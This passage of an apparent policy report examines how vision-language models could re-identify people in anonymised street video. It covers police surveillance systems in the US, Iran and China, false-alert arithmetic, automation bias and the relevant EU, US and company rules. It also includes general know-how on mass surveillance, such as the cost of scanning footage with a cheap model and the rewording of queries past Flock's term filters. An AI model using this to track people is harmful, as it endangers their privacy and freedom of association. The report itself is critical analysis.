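Whole-body blur destroys much of the action and still leaves most people easy to match. Among the methods that replace each person with a new one, MOSAIC gave the lowest matching rates, although its lead over DeepPrivacy2 on body matching is within the margin of error. MOSAIC is meant to preserve what people are doing, but its action similarity was only slightly higher than that of blur. On the museum clips it was slightly lower, at 90% compared with 93% for blur.

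Gait is the hardest clue to remove without spoiling the video, because it is part of the movement that researchers want to keep. MOSAIC halved the success rate of gait matching, but the rate was still 42.6%, compared with about 2% for guessing. Even with the grey masks, which move with the person, it was 21.3%.

How much privacy a city must give up depends on what the footage is for. Counting people requires only that a detector can find them, so MOSAIC would be enough, but a city using grey masks would have to count people before masking them. Spotting fights depends on posture and movement, and it was somewhat less accurate in Benschop and colleagues' tests when generated bodies replaced real ones. A study of shop signs could put a grey mask over every passer-by and lose very little useful information.

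*StablePrivacy* (2026) tests its anonymisation method by training a person matcher on anonymised pictures and trying it on real ones. The matcher came closer to the accuracy of one trained on the originals than it did with rival methods. This may protect the people in the training pictures, but it also produces a better tool for tracking everyone else.

### Can a city call such footage anonymous?

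A city could point out that the test in Recital 26 is based on the means "reasonably likely to be used", and that some of these attacks rely on strong assumptions. CAIAMAR's simulated attacker already had a clear picture of each person in the same clothes. If the city deleted its originals, an outsider might have no comparable pictures. Five out of six of the attacker's top results were wrong, and a real attacker might struggle to tell which ones. Demanding perfect anonymity could leave researchers with no footage, or lead the city to let them use the raw recordings under a confidentiality agreement, which protects passers-by less.

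The case against removing identities this way is stronger, at least for realistic replacements. Shop cameras, doorbells and phones film the same streets, so pictures to compare with the footage may be easy to find. People who know the courier need no software to recognise them, and Aufschläger and colleagues accept that acquaintances may still recognise somebody from their build and pose. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues write that "no person-preserving anonymization erases identity", and they tested only ready-made attackers.

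A city also can't recall footage once people have downloaded it, so the protection has to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. In 2020, anyone who published strongly blurred faces could cite research as evidence that nobody could restore them, but five years later Revelio identified 93 out of 97 such faces.

On this evidence, repainting people in footage makes them harder to identify but does not anonymise them. Solid masks over whole bodies, plates and private text come closer to anonymising the footage, provided the software misses nothing in any frame and the city deletes the originals. For traffic research, the city may not need to publish any video, since hourly counts of people crossing the square in each direction would answer many of the same questions.

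## What would automated surveillance and enforcement make possible?

Police in several countries already use software to search for people by face, clothing or movements. Few of these systems clearly depend on a VLM. Most use specialist models or metadata (stored details of a sighting, such as the plate number, time and place). The table shows what six of them mainly rely on.

| System | What it does | What does the main work |
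|---|---|---|
| Flock's OS Investigate (in testing) | Finds vehicles and people that fit a pattern of movement | Metadata search, with requests in plain language |
| Flock's FreeForm | Finds people or vehicles that fit a written description | A VLM or an embedding model |
| Axon's Fusus | Puts a city's cameras and police records on one screen | Software that pools data from other tools |
| Project NOLA, New Orleans | Sends an alert when a listed person passes a camera | Specialist face recognition |
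| Veritone's Track | Follows a person by build, hair and clothing | Appearance matching, probably by a specialist model |
| Iran's Nazer app | Collects reports of women without headscarves in vehicles | Human informants |

### Searches that need no suspect

OS Investigate lets police start with a pattern and search for people who fit it. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED investigation in which reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. An officer enters a place, a time period and a behaviour. Of the ready-made prompts WIRED examined, 19 look for patterns and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. One flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another finds people with more than two arrests in two years, maps their homes and requests a detailed "workup" on three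 of them. The tool can also link a plate to names, addresses, relatives and online accounts.

The plate readers have already turned each passing car into a line of text, so none of this requires a model that can interpret pictures. According to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*, Flock is testing the tool with a small group of agencies and says its features may change before release. WIRED's reporters saw the interface but not the checks on Flock's servers, so Flock may block some of the searches the interface offers.

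Flock's FreeForm tool searches pictures. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used it at least hundreds of times to look for people, with queries such as "person on skateboard". Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. 404 Media describes the technology only as AI and image recognition, which could mean a VLM or a CLIP-style embedding model. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that free-form search needs a full video camera and doesn't work on a plate reader. Flock's software also has a watch list for descriptions. An officer marks part of a city, and the software monitors the cameras there until someone appears who fits the description, such as a person in hospital scrubs.

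Many police departments bring such tools together in a real-time crime centre, a room where staff follow cameras and other data as events happen. Hundreds of American departments have one, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026). Fusus, a leading program for these centres, combines data from street cameras, body cameras, plate readers, gunshot detectors, emergency calls and the cameras of businesses that opt in. Just over 100 agencies used it in 2024, and its owner, Axon, says the number has since more than doubled. Fusus can make the other tools more powerful without recognising anybody itself, because an analyst no longer has to log in to 40 systems to follow one person.

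### Live face recognition in New Orleans

New Orleans is the first American city known to have a live face recognition network. The non-profit Project NOLA runs it, using video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property, about 200 of which can recognise faces. In December 2025, Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reported that the system was set to detect about 250 people and produced hundreds of hits on busy days. Police or federal agencies wanted some of those people. Project NOLA's founder, the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, was tracking others because they seemed to be involved in serious crime.

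Officers who installed Project NOLA's app received an alert with a location whenever the software found a match. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) reports that police used the technology in dozens of arrests from 2023 onwards. The city's police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025 over doubts about their legality, but the group still sent the police unsolicited tips and ran searches for state and federal agencies.

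Veritone's Track identifies people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. It doesn't need a face, so it can follow somebody who wears a mask. The Marshall Project notes that, for the same reason, most laws on police use of identifying technology don't cover it.

### Dress codes in Iran and ethnicity in China

Iran uses simpler tools to enforce its compulsory headscarf law. In March 2025, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported on Nazer, a police app that vetted members of the public use to report uncovered women in vehicles. Users can add the place, date, time and plate number, according to AccessWDUN. An update in September 2024 let them also report women in ambulances, taxis and public transport, and the authorities have continued to confiscate women's cars, according to *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*.

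The mission also described drones over public places and face recognition at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran. It was less sure about cameras on major roads, which are only "believed to be" involved, according to Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. With Nazer, a person has to notice the bare head before the plate can identify the car. A VLM could detect bare heads instead, which would make the state less dependent on willing informants.

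The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used specialist face-analysis software to screen residents 500,000 times in one month to see whether they were Uyghurs, an ethnic group. This was several years before VLMs were widely available. Because the software guessed ethnicity from appearance, it would have missed some Uyghurs and flagged other people by mistake.

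### What cheap analysis changes

Most police video is never watched. The sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, records thousands of hours of body camera video a month, according to R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026). The office recently received almost $1 million from the Department of Justice for an AI system that flags arrests, pursuits and uses of force and makes the footage searchable.

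Once footage is searchable, police can use it for purposes nobody had in mind when the camera was installed. This has already happened with plate readers such as Flock's. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* concerns a search for a woman after she had an abortion. Stanley reports that the federal immigration agency ICE also uses Flock's data, although local police departments and private customers install the cameras.

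A VLM could extend this to people on foot. Suppose police want to know who met a certain man near the square last month, and twenty cameras recorded the area day and night. The 30 days of footage come to 14,400 hours, which would take one officer almost seven years of 40-hour weeks to watch. At the earlier estimate of $2.40 per camera per day, a cheap VLM could process all of it for $1,440. It would miss many meetings, but at that price the police could try the search on a hunch.

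Starting a search from behaviour also puts many innocent people under suspicion when the behaviour is common. Suppose 40,000 drivers in a city visit three shops in three days, and 20 of them are shoplifters. A search for that pattern would flag all 40,000, and only one in 2,000 would be a shoplifter. The same kind of search can be good detective work when the pattern is rare. If four shops report thefts on one afternoon and only two cars stopped near all of them, both cars deserve a closer look. OS Investigate's published prompts don't appear to require a pattern that narrow.

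A user of the tool can also go from a plate to the people in the driver's social network. Constantin cautions that an inferred link between two vehicles doesn't mean their owners know each other. Even repeated encounters can link thousands of pairs of strangers, as the earlier example of 500 commuters showed. A VLM could add evidence that plate readers lack, such as whether two people spoke or exchanged a parcel. But in crowds, more than three quarters of the groups that Gemini 3 Pro reported were wrong.

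### Enforcing minor rules everywhere

Police already use camera networks for very small matters. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 log entries in which police gave loitering as a reason for pulling footage of people in cars and on foot. A short label may hide a more serious inquiry, such as one into drug dealing, so the logs don't prove that police cared about the loitering itself. But they do show that officers could get footage by giving a reason that would also fit a courier waiting for a customer.

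Speed cameras have enforced one rule automatically for decades, but each new rule used to need its own sensor or trained model. With a VLM, a city could write a rule as a sentence and apply it to every camera it owns. The city might look for cycling on the pavement one week and dropped cigarette ends the next.

Automated enforcement would make existing penalties much harsher in practice, because legislators set them when police caught few offenders. Suppose the fine for cycling on the pavement is $100 and police catch one offence in 200. The average cost to cyclists is 50 cents per offence. If cameras caught nine offences in ten, it would be $90. A council could lower the fine, but it would give up revenue by doing so.

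Automatic enforcement could make policing less selective, since a camera that fines every pavement cyclist leaves less room for an officer to stop only the young men. This holds only if the cameras cover rich and poor streets alike and the model makes similar errors for everybody. The face-matching results give little reason to assume that the errors would be similar.

Checking false alarms would also be expensive. At the rate in Cavasin and colleagues' test, 10,000 cameras would produce about 600,000 false alarms a day for each type of offence. If checking one took 30 seconds, the city would need 625 people working eight-hour shifts. A city might pay for careful checking of a short list in a murder inquiry, but it would be tempted to mail a $100 fine without checking and let the cyclist appeal.

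### The ACLU's argument

Stanley argues that nobody would pay for several officers to stand on every block and note what each passer-by wears and carries and who is with them, because in most places almost nothing happens. Software makes similar surveillance affordable. Stanley expects that, unless society limits it, cameras and AI will check compliance with nearly every rule, law and employer's instruction that can be enforced by sight.

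The argument holds whether or not the software is accurate. If it is unreliable but good enough that people stop checking its results, it will lead to false accusations. If it becomes reliable, institutions will use it to collect more information and to judge people in more parts of their lives.

Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told NPR that following someone or staking out a house used to take time and staff, and that this "friction" limited surveillance even where the law didn't. A police force with only enough officers for ten stakeouts had to choose the ten most promising suspects.

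Stanley and Yu (2026), in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, worry about who holds the data. Axon, Flock and Motorola Solutions each want to supply police departments' central software, and AI gives them more reason to pool data, because a company with more data can promise better products. Police records include people officers investigated but never charged. Documents from Dunwoody, Georgia, indicated that Flock employees regularly watched live video from places including a Jewish community centre's pool and gymnastics area. Flock says its staff see customers' data only in tightly controlled, audited circumstances.

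The evidence for misuse is strong. Gizmodo cites a Washington Post count of at least fifty officers charged with or accused of misusing Flock cameras, in many cases to stalk women. Those officers needed a search they could run alone in seconds, but they didn't need a VLM. Watching an ex-girlfriend in person would have been harder to do during a shift.

The prediction about nearly every rule is less certain, because of both cost and public opposition. The more reliable VLMs still cost several times as much as the cheap ones, and checking their output adds to the cost. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that DeFlock, a campaign group, had counted 23 cases since July in which governments ended or rejected contracts or switched cameras off. Stanley predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, so these cases don't refute the prediction, but they make the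 outcome look less inevitable.

### The case for use

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a hypothetical county fair where a 15-year-old girl is missing and many of the visitors look like her. An officer's body camera picks out the missing girl, who has brown hair and a red hoodie, in the queue for a funnel cake.

The example is imaginary, but police report real successes. A lieutenant in Greenville County, South Carolina, told NPR that Fusus had helped find a man who shot an officer and fled, by combining city footage with license plate data. *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a collection of more than 3,000 cases in which police used Flock's technology to find suspects, vehicles or missing people. According to Axios, such cameras have helped find about 10,000 missing people. Austin ended its Flock contract in June 2025, and its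 mayor, Kirk Watson, later said the technology could have helped police catch three suspects in a shooting spree sooner.

These numbers don't show how much difference the technology made. Flock chose the 3,000 cases because they ended well, and police would have solved some of them anyway. They also don't show how many searches found nothing or led to the wrong person. Still, a network that records where millions of cars go very likely helped to find some of them, and in an abduction a few hours can matter a lot. The benefit is probably real but smaller than the totals suggest.

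The R Street Institute's best-supported example is the less dramatic work of hiding faces and private details in body-camera footage, which police have to do before releasing it. According to a 2023 city study, each minute of video took the Spokane police about 11 minutes of staff time and cost $8.36, or about $500 per hour of footage. Software could save much of that time and money, though somebody would still have to look for frames in which it missed a face.

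Checking AI output can take up the time the AI saves. In a 2024 randomised trial cited by the R Street Institute, software that drafted police reports didn't make officers more efficient, because they spent the time they saved correcting the drafts. The institute supports AI on body cameras provided people verify the output, but that leaves open how well they can do so.

### A thousand wrong alerts

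Suppose a million people pass a city's cameras in a day, and the police are looking for 100 of them. If the software detects 95% of the people sought and has a false match rate of 0.1% per passer-by, it gives 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones (999,900 × 0.001), so fewer than one alert in eleven is correct. The table shows how the result changes with the number of people sought and the false match rate.

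| People sought among a million | False match rate per passer-by | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.1% | about 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A large network could reach a million a day with 500 cameras that each film 2,000 passers-by.

The 0.1% is a rate per passer-by. With 100 people on the list, it requires a false match rate of about 0.001% per comparison, and a longer list would need an even lower one. Police in Edmonton, Canada, tested face recognition on body cameras in 2025 with a list of about 7,000 people. At 0.001% per comparison, a list that long would wrongly flag nearly 7% of passers-by, or about 68,000 in a million. (Edmonton's officers received no live alerts during the trial, and investigators reviewed the footage afterwards.)

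The wrong alerts would also fall on some people more than others. If a commuter looks like somebody on the watchlist, the software may flag them every morning. Over a month, a few thousand people might account for most of the errors.

Published figures from real systems are scarce. An interviewer in Katie Couric Media's *A Privacy Expert on the Outrage Over Flock Cameras* cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of Flock's stolen-vehicle identifications were false. That is worrying because a plate is much easier to match than a face, although out-of-date lists of stolen cars may explain part of it. Michigan Public reports hundreds of hits a day in New Orleans from a list of 250 people, but not how many were right. The same few people may have passed many cameras, or many of the hits may have been wrong.

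### When human review helps

Reviewers could remove most of the thousand wrong alerts if they had good pictures and enough time. Checking all 1,095 alerts at two minutes each would take about 37 hours, or a day's work for five people. If the reviewers rejected 95% of the wrong alerts and kept 90% of the right ones, about 86 right and 50 wrong alerts would reach an officer, so nearly two thirds would be correct.

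If the reviewers trusted the software and rejected only half of the wrong alerts, 500 wrong ones would remain. Even if they kept all 95 correct alerts, only 16% of the alerts they kept would be correct. The R Street Institute calls this tendency to defer to computers automation bias. In Sony and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o similarly accepted most of a specialist's wrong matches after receiving the specialist's verdict. Hiding the software's score from human reviewers might therefore help, and it would cost almost nothing.

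Face recognition also produces errors that are unusually hard for people to catch. The software searches a million passers-by and selects those who look most like the person sought, so a reviewer who compares the same two photographs also sees similar faces and may approve a false match.

Independent evidence is a much better check on a face match than a closer look at the face. In 2025, a Tennessee woman spent five months in jail because a false face match tied her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Work records or phone data might have cleared her even if a closer look had not. The R Street Institute also cites at least eight Americans whom police wrongfully arrested after false matches. The total number of arrests that began with a face match isn't known, so an error rate can't be calculated from these cases.

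The harm from a wrong alert depends on how officers respond to it. At a fair with 5,000 visitors, one in a hundred might fit the missing girl's description, producing about 50 alerts. An officer with her photograph could dismiss most of them at a glance and politely ask the rest their names. If the alerts were for an armed robber, the officer might draw a gun on 50 innocent people. The missing girl's case is therefore a good reason to search one place for a few hours, but a weak reason to run the same search across a city all year.

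Reviewing alerts for accuracy can't prevent misuse of a correct match, such as when an officer looks up an ex-partner's car. Auditing the searches themselves is the safeguard against that. OS Investigate asks officers for a reason but apparently doesn't require any particular detail. Flock says its new audit tool has exposed more misuse. The ACLU replies in *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* that nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of offenders or 5% without knowing how many there are. An outside auditor could estimate that number by checking a random sample of searches against case files.

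### Protest and association

In 2025, Flock ran a webinar on how police could use its tools and their own databases to monitor the No Kings protests against the Trump administration, according to a 404 Media report quoted in beSpacific's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (2026). The webinar also covered emergency response. Police have legitimate reasons to watch a large crowd, such as keeping a route open for ambulances or finding someone who threw a bottle.

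Those purposes rarely require a list of who attended. Police can make such a list if they keep the footage and can search it later by placard, banner or T-shirt. For the nine protesters on the square, a VLM could find the placards, a specialist model could follow the people who carried them, and a plate reader could supply a name when one of them got into a car. Each step adds errors, so the list might include a bystander who stopped to read a placard, or the family that passed the protesters on its way home.

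People may also stay away from a place or event if they think a list of attendees exists, even if nobody makes one. There is no measurement of this effect for any of the deployments described here. A bar owner who hosts one of Project NOLA's cameras told Michigan Public that people "tend to behave" when somebody is watching. Deterring someone who might start a fight is a benefit, but the same pressure acts on a person deciding whether to join a lawful protest or walk into a mosque.

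A promise to watch only people who commit crimes is a weak general assurance, because governments decide what counts as a crime. In Iran, a woman who drives with her hair uncovered is breaking the law. Michelle Iezzi, a Maryland police official, told NPR that her department looks only at people who commit crimes. That may be true of her department, but the ACLU lists a case in which a Kansas town used plate readers against a man who had written an opinion article. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, asks what would happen if a government wanted to silence a group and found that its predecessors had already built the surveillance system.

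### Don't specialist tools already allow all this?

Automated surveillance and enforcement already work largely without VLMs. Project NOLA needs only face recognition, OS Investigate can do most of its work with license-plate records, and Iran punishes women with the help of an app and informants. Specialist models are also more accurate than VLMs at matching and naming people in large searches. Someone who worries only about VLMs could therefore overlook most existing surveillance.

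A VLM adds the ability to search for things that no developer planned for. Stanley gives the example of a model that could find a zebra without having seen a photograph of one, because it has learned that a zebra resembles a striped horse. On a street, such a model might find a badge for a campaign that began last week. An older system would need labelled examples of the badge, and the campaign might be over before anyone had collected them.

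Plain language also lets more people run such searches, including people with bad intentions. Stanley's examples include a request for an alert whenever a Black man enters the neighbourhood. Flock blocks some search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, according to TechRadar. 404 Media still found searches that mentioned race, perhaps because they predate the block or officers worded them differently. A filter on the word "Muslim" would not stop a search for headscarves, and filtering out headscarves would also block a search for a missing woman wearing one.

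Unreliable results currently limit the usefulness of this flexibility. The trade publication IPVM tested one company's VLM-based product and, as Stanley reports, found some results incredibly impressive and others incredibly bad. For now, a VLM is probably most useful to police for searching and connecting the output of specialist tools, with a person checking the few results that matter. Rules aimed at a single technology will therefore miss much of this surveillance. FreeForm and Track would remain in use after a ban on face recognition, as would Project NOLA's cameras after a ban on VLMs.

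## Which laws and company rules limit these uses?

Legislators wrote most rules on recognising people in public with faces in mind, but a VLM can find someone without using the face. Three example searches help to test the rules. In the first, police search a camera archive for "red jacket, black backpack". In the second, software picks out a group of people whom cameras recorded together near a mosque. In the third, police compare a suspect's photograph with every face in last month's footage.

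### What the EU AI Act bans

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission issued guidelines on how to interpret the bans, but these don't bind the courts.

One of the Act's bans stops police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places. This term covers software that compares the faces or other bodily features of passers-by with a database, from a distance and without their cooperation. Short delays still count as real time, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a moment before they run the search. The Act doesn't set a maximum length for a short delay.

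There are three exceptions. Police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. National law must allow the use, and the police must first assess its effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. The online guide *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that in an emergency, police can start before getting approval if they request it within 24 hours.

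The ban covers only police use of such systems and leaves companies free to sell them, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). A shop that runs live face recognition is also outside the ban, although data protection law still applies to it.

A separate ban covers software that sorts individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Somebody must sell, deploy or use the system; it must be a biometric categorisation system; it must categorise individuals; it must use their biometric data to do so; and it must infer a sensitive trait. The ban applies regardless of accuracy, so it would cover a program that guesses from people's faces whether they are gay,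 even if every guess were wrong.

The fourth condition matters most for street video. The Act defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Faces count as such characteristics and gait probably does too, but a headscarf is clothing, so software that infers religion from a headscarf probably falls outside this ban. That software may still do more harm than software that guesses from the face, because it will be right more often.

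The ban also has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including for law enforcement. On a broad reading, police could filter their own recordings by ethnicity, which is much of what the ban seems meant to prevent. The Act's explanatory text gives the example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour, which favours a narrower reading.

### The delay for stored footage

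The EU AI Act allows police to search stored footage for a face but classes the software as high-risk, which brings extra duties. To look for a particular suspect, police will need approval from a court or similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making a first attempt to identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. The Act also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Police may not make a decision that harms someone based on a match alone, and in most cases two people must confirm the match.

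None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an EU amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement. The table uses the new dates from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

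| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on live identification by police and on sorting by sensitive traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about biometric categorisation, with an exception for detecting crime | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for searching stored footage for faces | 2 December 2027 |

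A police force that wants to use face recognition in December 2026 therefore has an incentive to record first and search later. The EU's 2016 directive on police data partly closes this gap by letting officers use biometric data to identify somebody, or process data that reveal religion, only where strictly necessary. But "strictly necessary" leaves more room for argument than a requirement that a judge approve the search.

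### The Fourth Amendment and tracking in public

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant for anything that legally counts as a search, so most disputes are about whether looking at something qualifies. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that following a car with a radio beeper was not a search, because anybody could see the car on a public road.

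The Supreme Court has since weakened that rule as tracking has become cheap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of phone location records. Nobody could have followed a person so completely before, and the records let police look back at anyone's movements, even if they had not suspected that person at the time.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of the bank around the time it happened. Google gave them anonymous records for 19 users, the police narrowed these to nine, and Google then named three. The Court held that this was a search even though the records covered only two hours. The vote was 6 to 3, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence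 Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Searching a camera archive for who was on a square is much like asking who was near a bank at five o'clock, so part of the Court's reasoning would carry over. The Court held that choosing two hours from an all-encompassing database doesn't make the intrusion smaller, because police can pick the hours that interest them afterwards. It also held that whether something is a search doesn't depend on what it finds, so police probably couldn't defend a VLM search by pointing out that the model is often wrong.

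Another part of the reasoning in *Carpenter* favours the police. The Court distinguished the beeper case partly because that tracking stayed on public roads, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' surgeries. Street cameras record people only in public. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* adds that *Carpenter* did not restrict conventional camera-based tools. That is true, but software that searches 10,000 cameras for one person is quite different from an officer watching one recording.

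Lower courts already disagree about number plates. In May 2026 a deputy in Oklahoma noticed a car with a California plate and searched Flock's database, which showed more than 50 sightings of it across several states in a month. He then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, and found methamphetamine. On 1 October Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence, relying heavily on *Chatrie*. She objected that police could "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period of time" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*).

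Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama reached the opposite conclusion in November. He found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive, held that the cameras provide only snapshots of a car on a public road, and declined to speculate about what Flock might be able to do in future, as Sanders reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (2026). Most earlier decisions had gone the same way, including a September ruling covered in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). But law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases point towards the cameras being unconstitutional.

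None of these trial-court rulings binds other judges. An appeals court may set a broader precedent in a case from Norfolk, Virginia, where residents are challenging the city's plate readers. The trial judge ruled against them in January, before *Chatrie*, but accepted that such cameras could become unconstitutional "someday", according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk’s License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) told the appeals court that police combine plate records with other data to infer who people are.

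In 2021 the same appeals court held that Baltimore conducted a search when it photographed most of the city from aeroplanes by day, although each person appeared only as a dot. The city kept the pictures for 45 days, so police could trace where a pedestrian at a crime scene had come from. A camera network with reliable re-identification would allow similar tracking, with more detail about each person but gaps between the cameras.

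If courts count sightings, pedestrians in a city centre may have a stronger case than Kyle did. Someone who passes five cameras each way on their commute would appear 200 times in 20 working days, four times as often as Kyle's car. That is still far fewer than the 720 locations a day that Google recorded. Linking those sightings to one person would also require much better matching across days than today's systems provide.

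The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, so it does not stop Project NOLA, a private group, from recording a street on its own initiative. A court would have to decide when the group's cooperation with the police makes it their agent. The usual remedy for a violation is to exclude the evidence from trial, which does little for people whom police track but never charge.

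### State and local rules

Illinois has the best-known American biometric law, which since 2008 has required private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless. The law exempts government agencies and contractors working for them, so it restricts a supermarket far more than a police department or its camera supplier. Texas and Washington also restrict companies' use of biometrics, but only their attorneys general can enforce those laws.

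Other laws apply to the police directly. San Francisco banned its city departments from using face recognition in 2019. A 2020 Washington State law requires agencies to get a warrant before using face recognition for ongoing surveillance, live identification or persistent tracking, with exceptions such as emergencies. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bars government bodies from using AI to identify people from biometric data without consent, but only if gathering the data would infringe a right those people already have. It's hard to say how much this adds to existing protections, because it's unclear what the Fourth Amendment covers in public.

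### Applying the rules to the three searches

The table shows which rules apply to each search, assuming the police run it on stored footage. "Disputed" means there are serious arguments on both sides.

| Rule | Red jacket, black backpack | Group near a mosque | Face match in last month's footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live identification by police | No | No | No |
| EU ban on sorting by sensitive traits | No | Disputed | No |
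| EU duties for stored footage, from December 2027 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Yes, with stricter conditions | Yes, with stricter conditions |
| Fourth Amendment | Disputed if police track somebody for weeks | Disputed if police track somebody for weeks | Disputed |
| Illinois biometric law | No | No | Only for private companies |
| San Francisco's face recognition ban | No | No | Yes |

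The clothing search falls outside nearly every biometric rule because clothing is not a bodily characteristic. European data protection law still applies, since a description that singles somebody out makes the footage personal data. If a specialist model then follows the person in the red jacket to other cameras, its embedding may capture build and gait as well as clothes. A regulator could argue that the embedding is biometric data, and the police could reply that the model mostly matches jackets. Nguyen and colleagues' model could match people from clothing alone but did better with the whole figure, which supports both arguments. In the United States, a single search of one afternoon's footage is unlikely to need a warrant under most rulings so far, although *Chatrie* makes that less certain.

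How the software grouped the people near the mosque determines whether the ban on sorting by sensitive traits applies. If it used only places, times and who stood near whom, it didn't use biometric data, and the ban probably doesn't apply. If it first matched faces to find out who came every Friday and then labelled those people Muslim, a court might find that the label rests on biometric data, though the police could argue that it rests on the mosque's address. The ban wouldn't cover a count of worshippers per hour, because a count doesn't categorise individuals.

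European data protection law handles this case better. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data are sensitive even if they reveal a protected trait only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal somebody's sexual orientation. That reasoning easily covers data showing that somebody regularly visits a mosque.

Americans would probably have to rely on laws protecting religious freedom and equal treatment, as well as search law. After the attacks of September 2001, New York's police watched mosques and, according to a lawsuit by Muslims in New Jersey, pointed cameras at them and recorded worshippers' number plates. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2015, and the city settled in 2018. The plaintiffs claimed that police had chosen whom to watch by religion, so their case didn't depend on the surveillance being a search.

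Of these uses, face matching has the clearest rules in Europe and some of the least clear in the United States. The EU's ban on live use doesn't apply because a month is too long to count as real time, but the duties for stored footage will apply from December 2027. To search quickly, the police may want to compute an embedding of every face in the archive beforehand, which would create a searchable database of everybody who walked past. The AI Act separately bans building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV, but it is debatable whether indexing a city's own recordings counts as "scraping".

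The US Supreme Court hasn't decided whether running a face through stored street footage is a search. A single match on one camera looks like an officer recognising somebody in a photograph, but a month of matches across a city looks more like the collection of phone location records that the Court held was a search in *Carpenter v. United States*. State and local rules differ, so a police department could need a warrant in Washington State, break local law in San Francisco, and face no specific rule elsewhere.

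### What the companies forbid

The usage policies of the large AI companies are broader than most of these laws because they cover tracking as well as face recognition. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement purposes". This closely follows the AI Act but applies worldwide. The policy also bans face recognition databases without consent, and profiling people to infer sensitive attributes. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids customers to "track a person's physical location" without consent and names face recognition as an example. Google's policy of December 2024 bans anything that "tracks or monitors people without their consent".

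Read literally, Google's wording would cover all three searches, including the one for a red jacket, as well as a search for a missing child. Google sensibly allows exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but it decides when they apply. A customer can break any of these policies without breaking the law. The company concerned may not notice, and if it does, it usually closes the account.

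### Anthropic and the Pentagon

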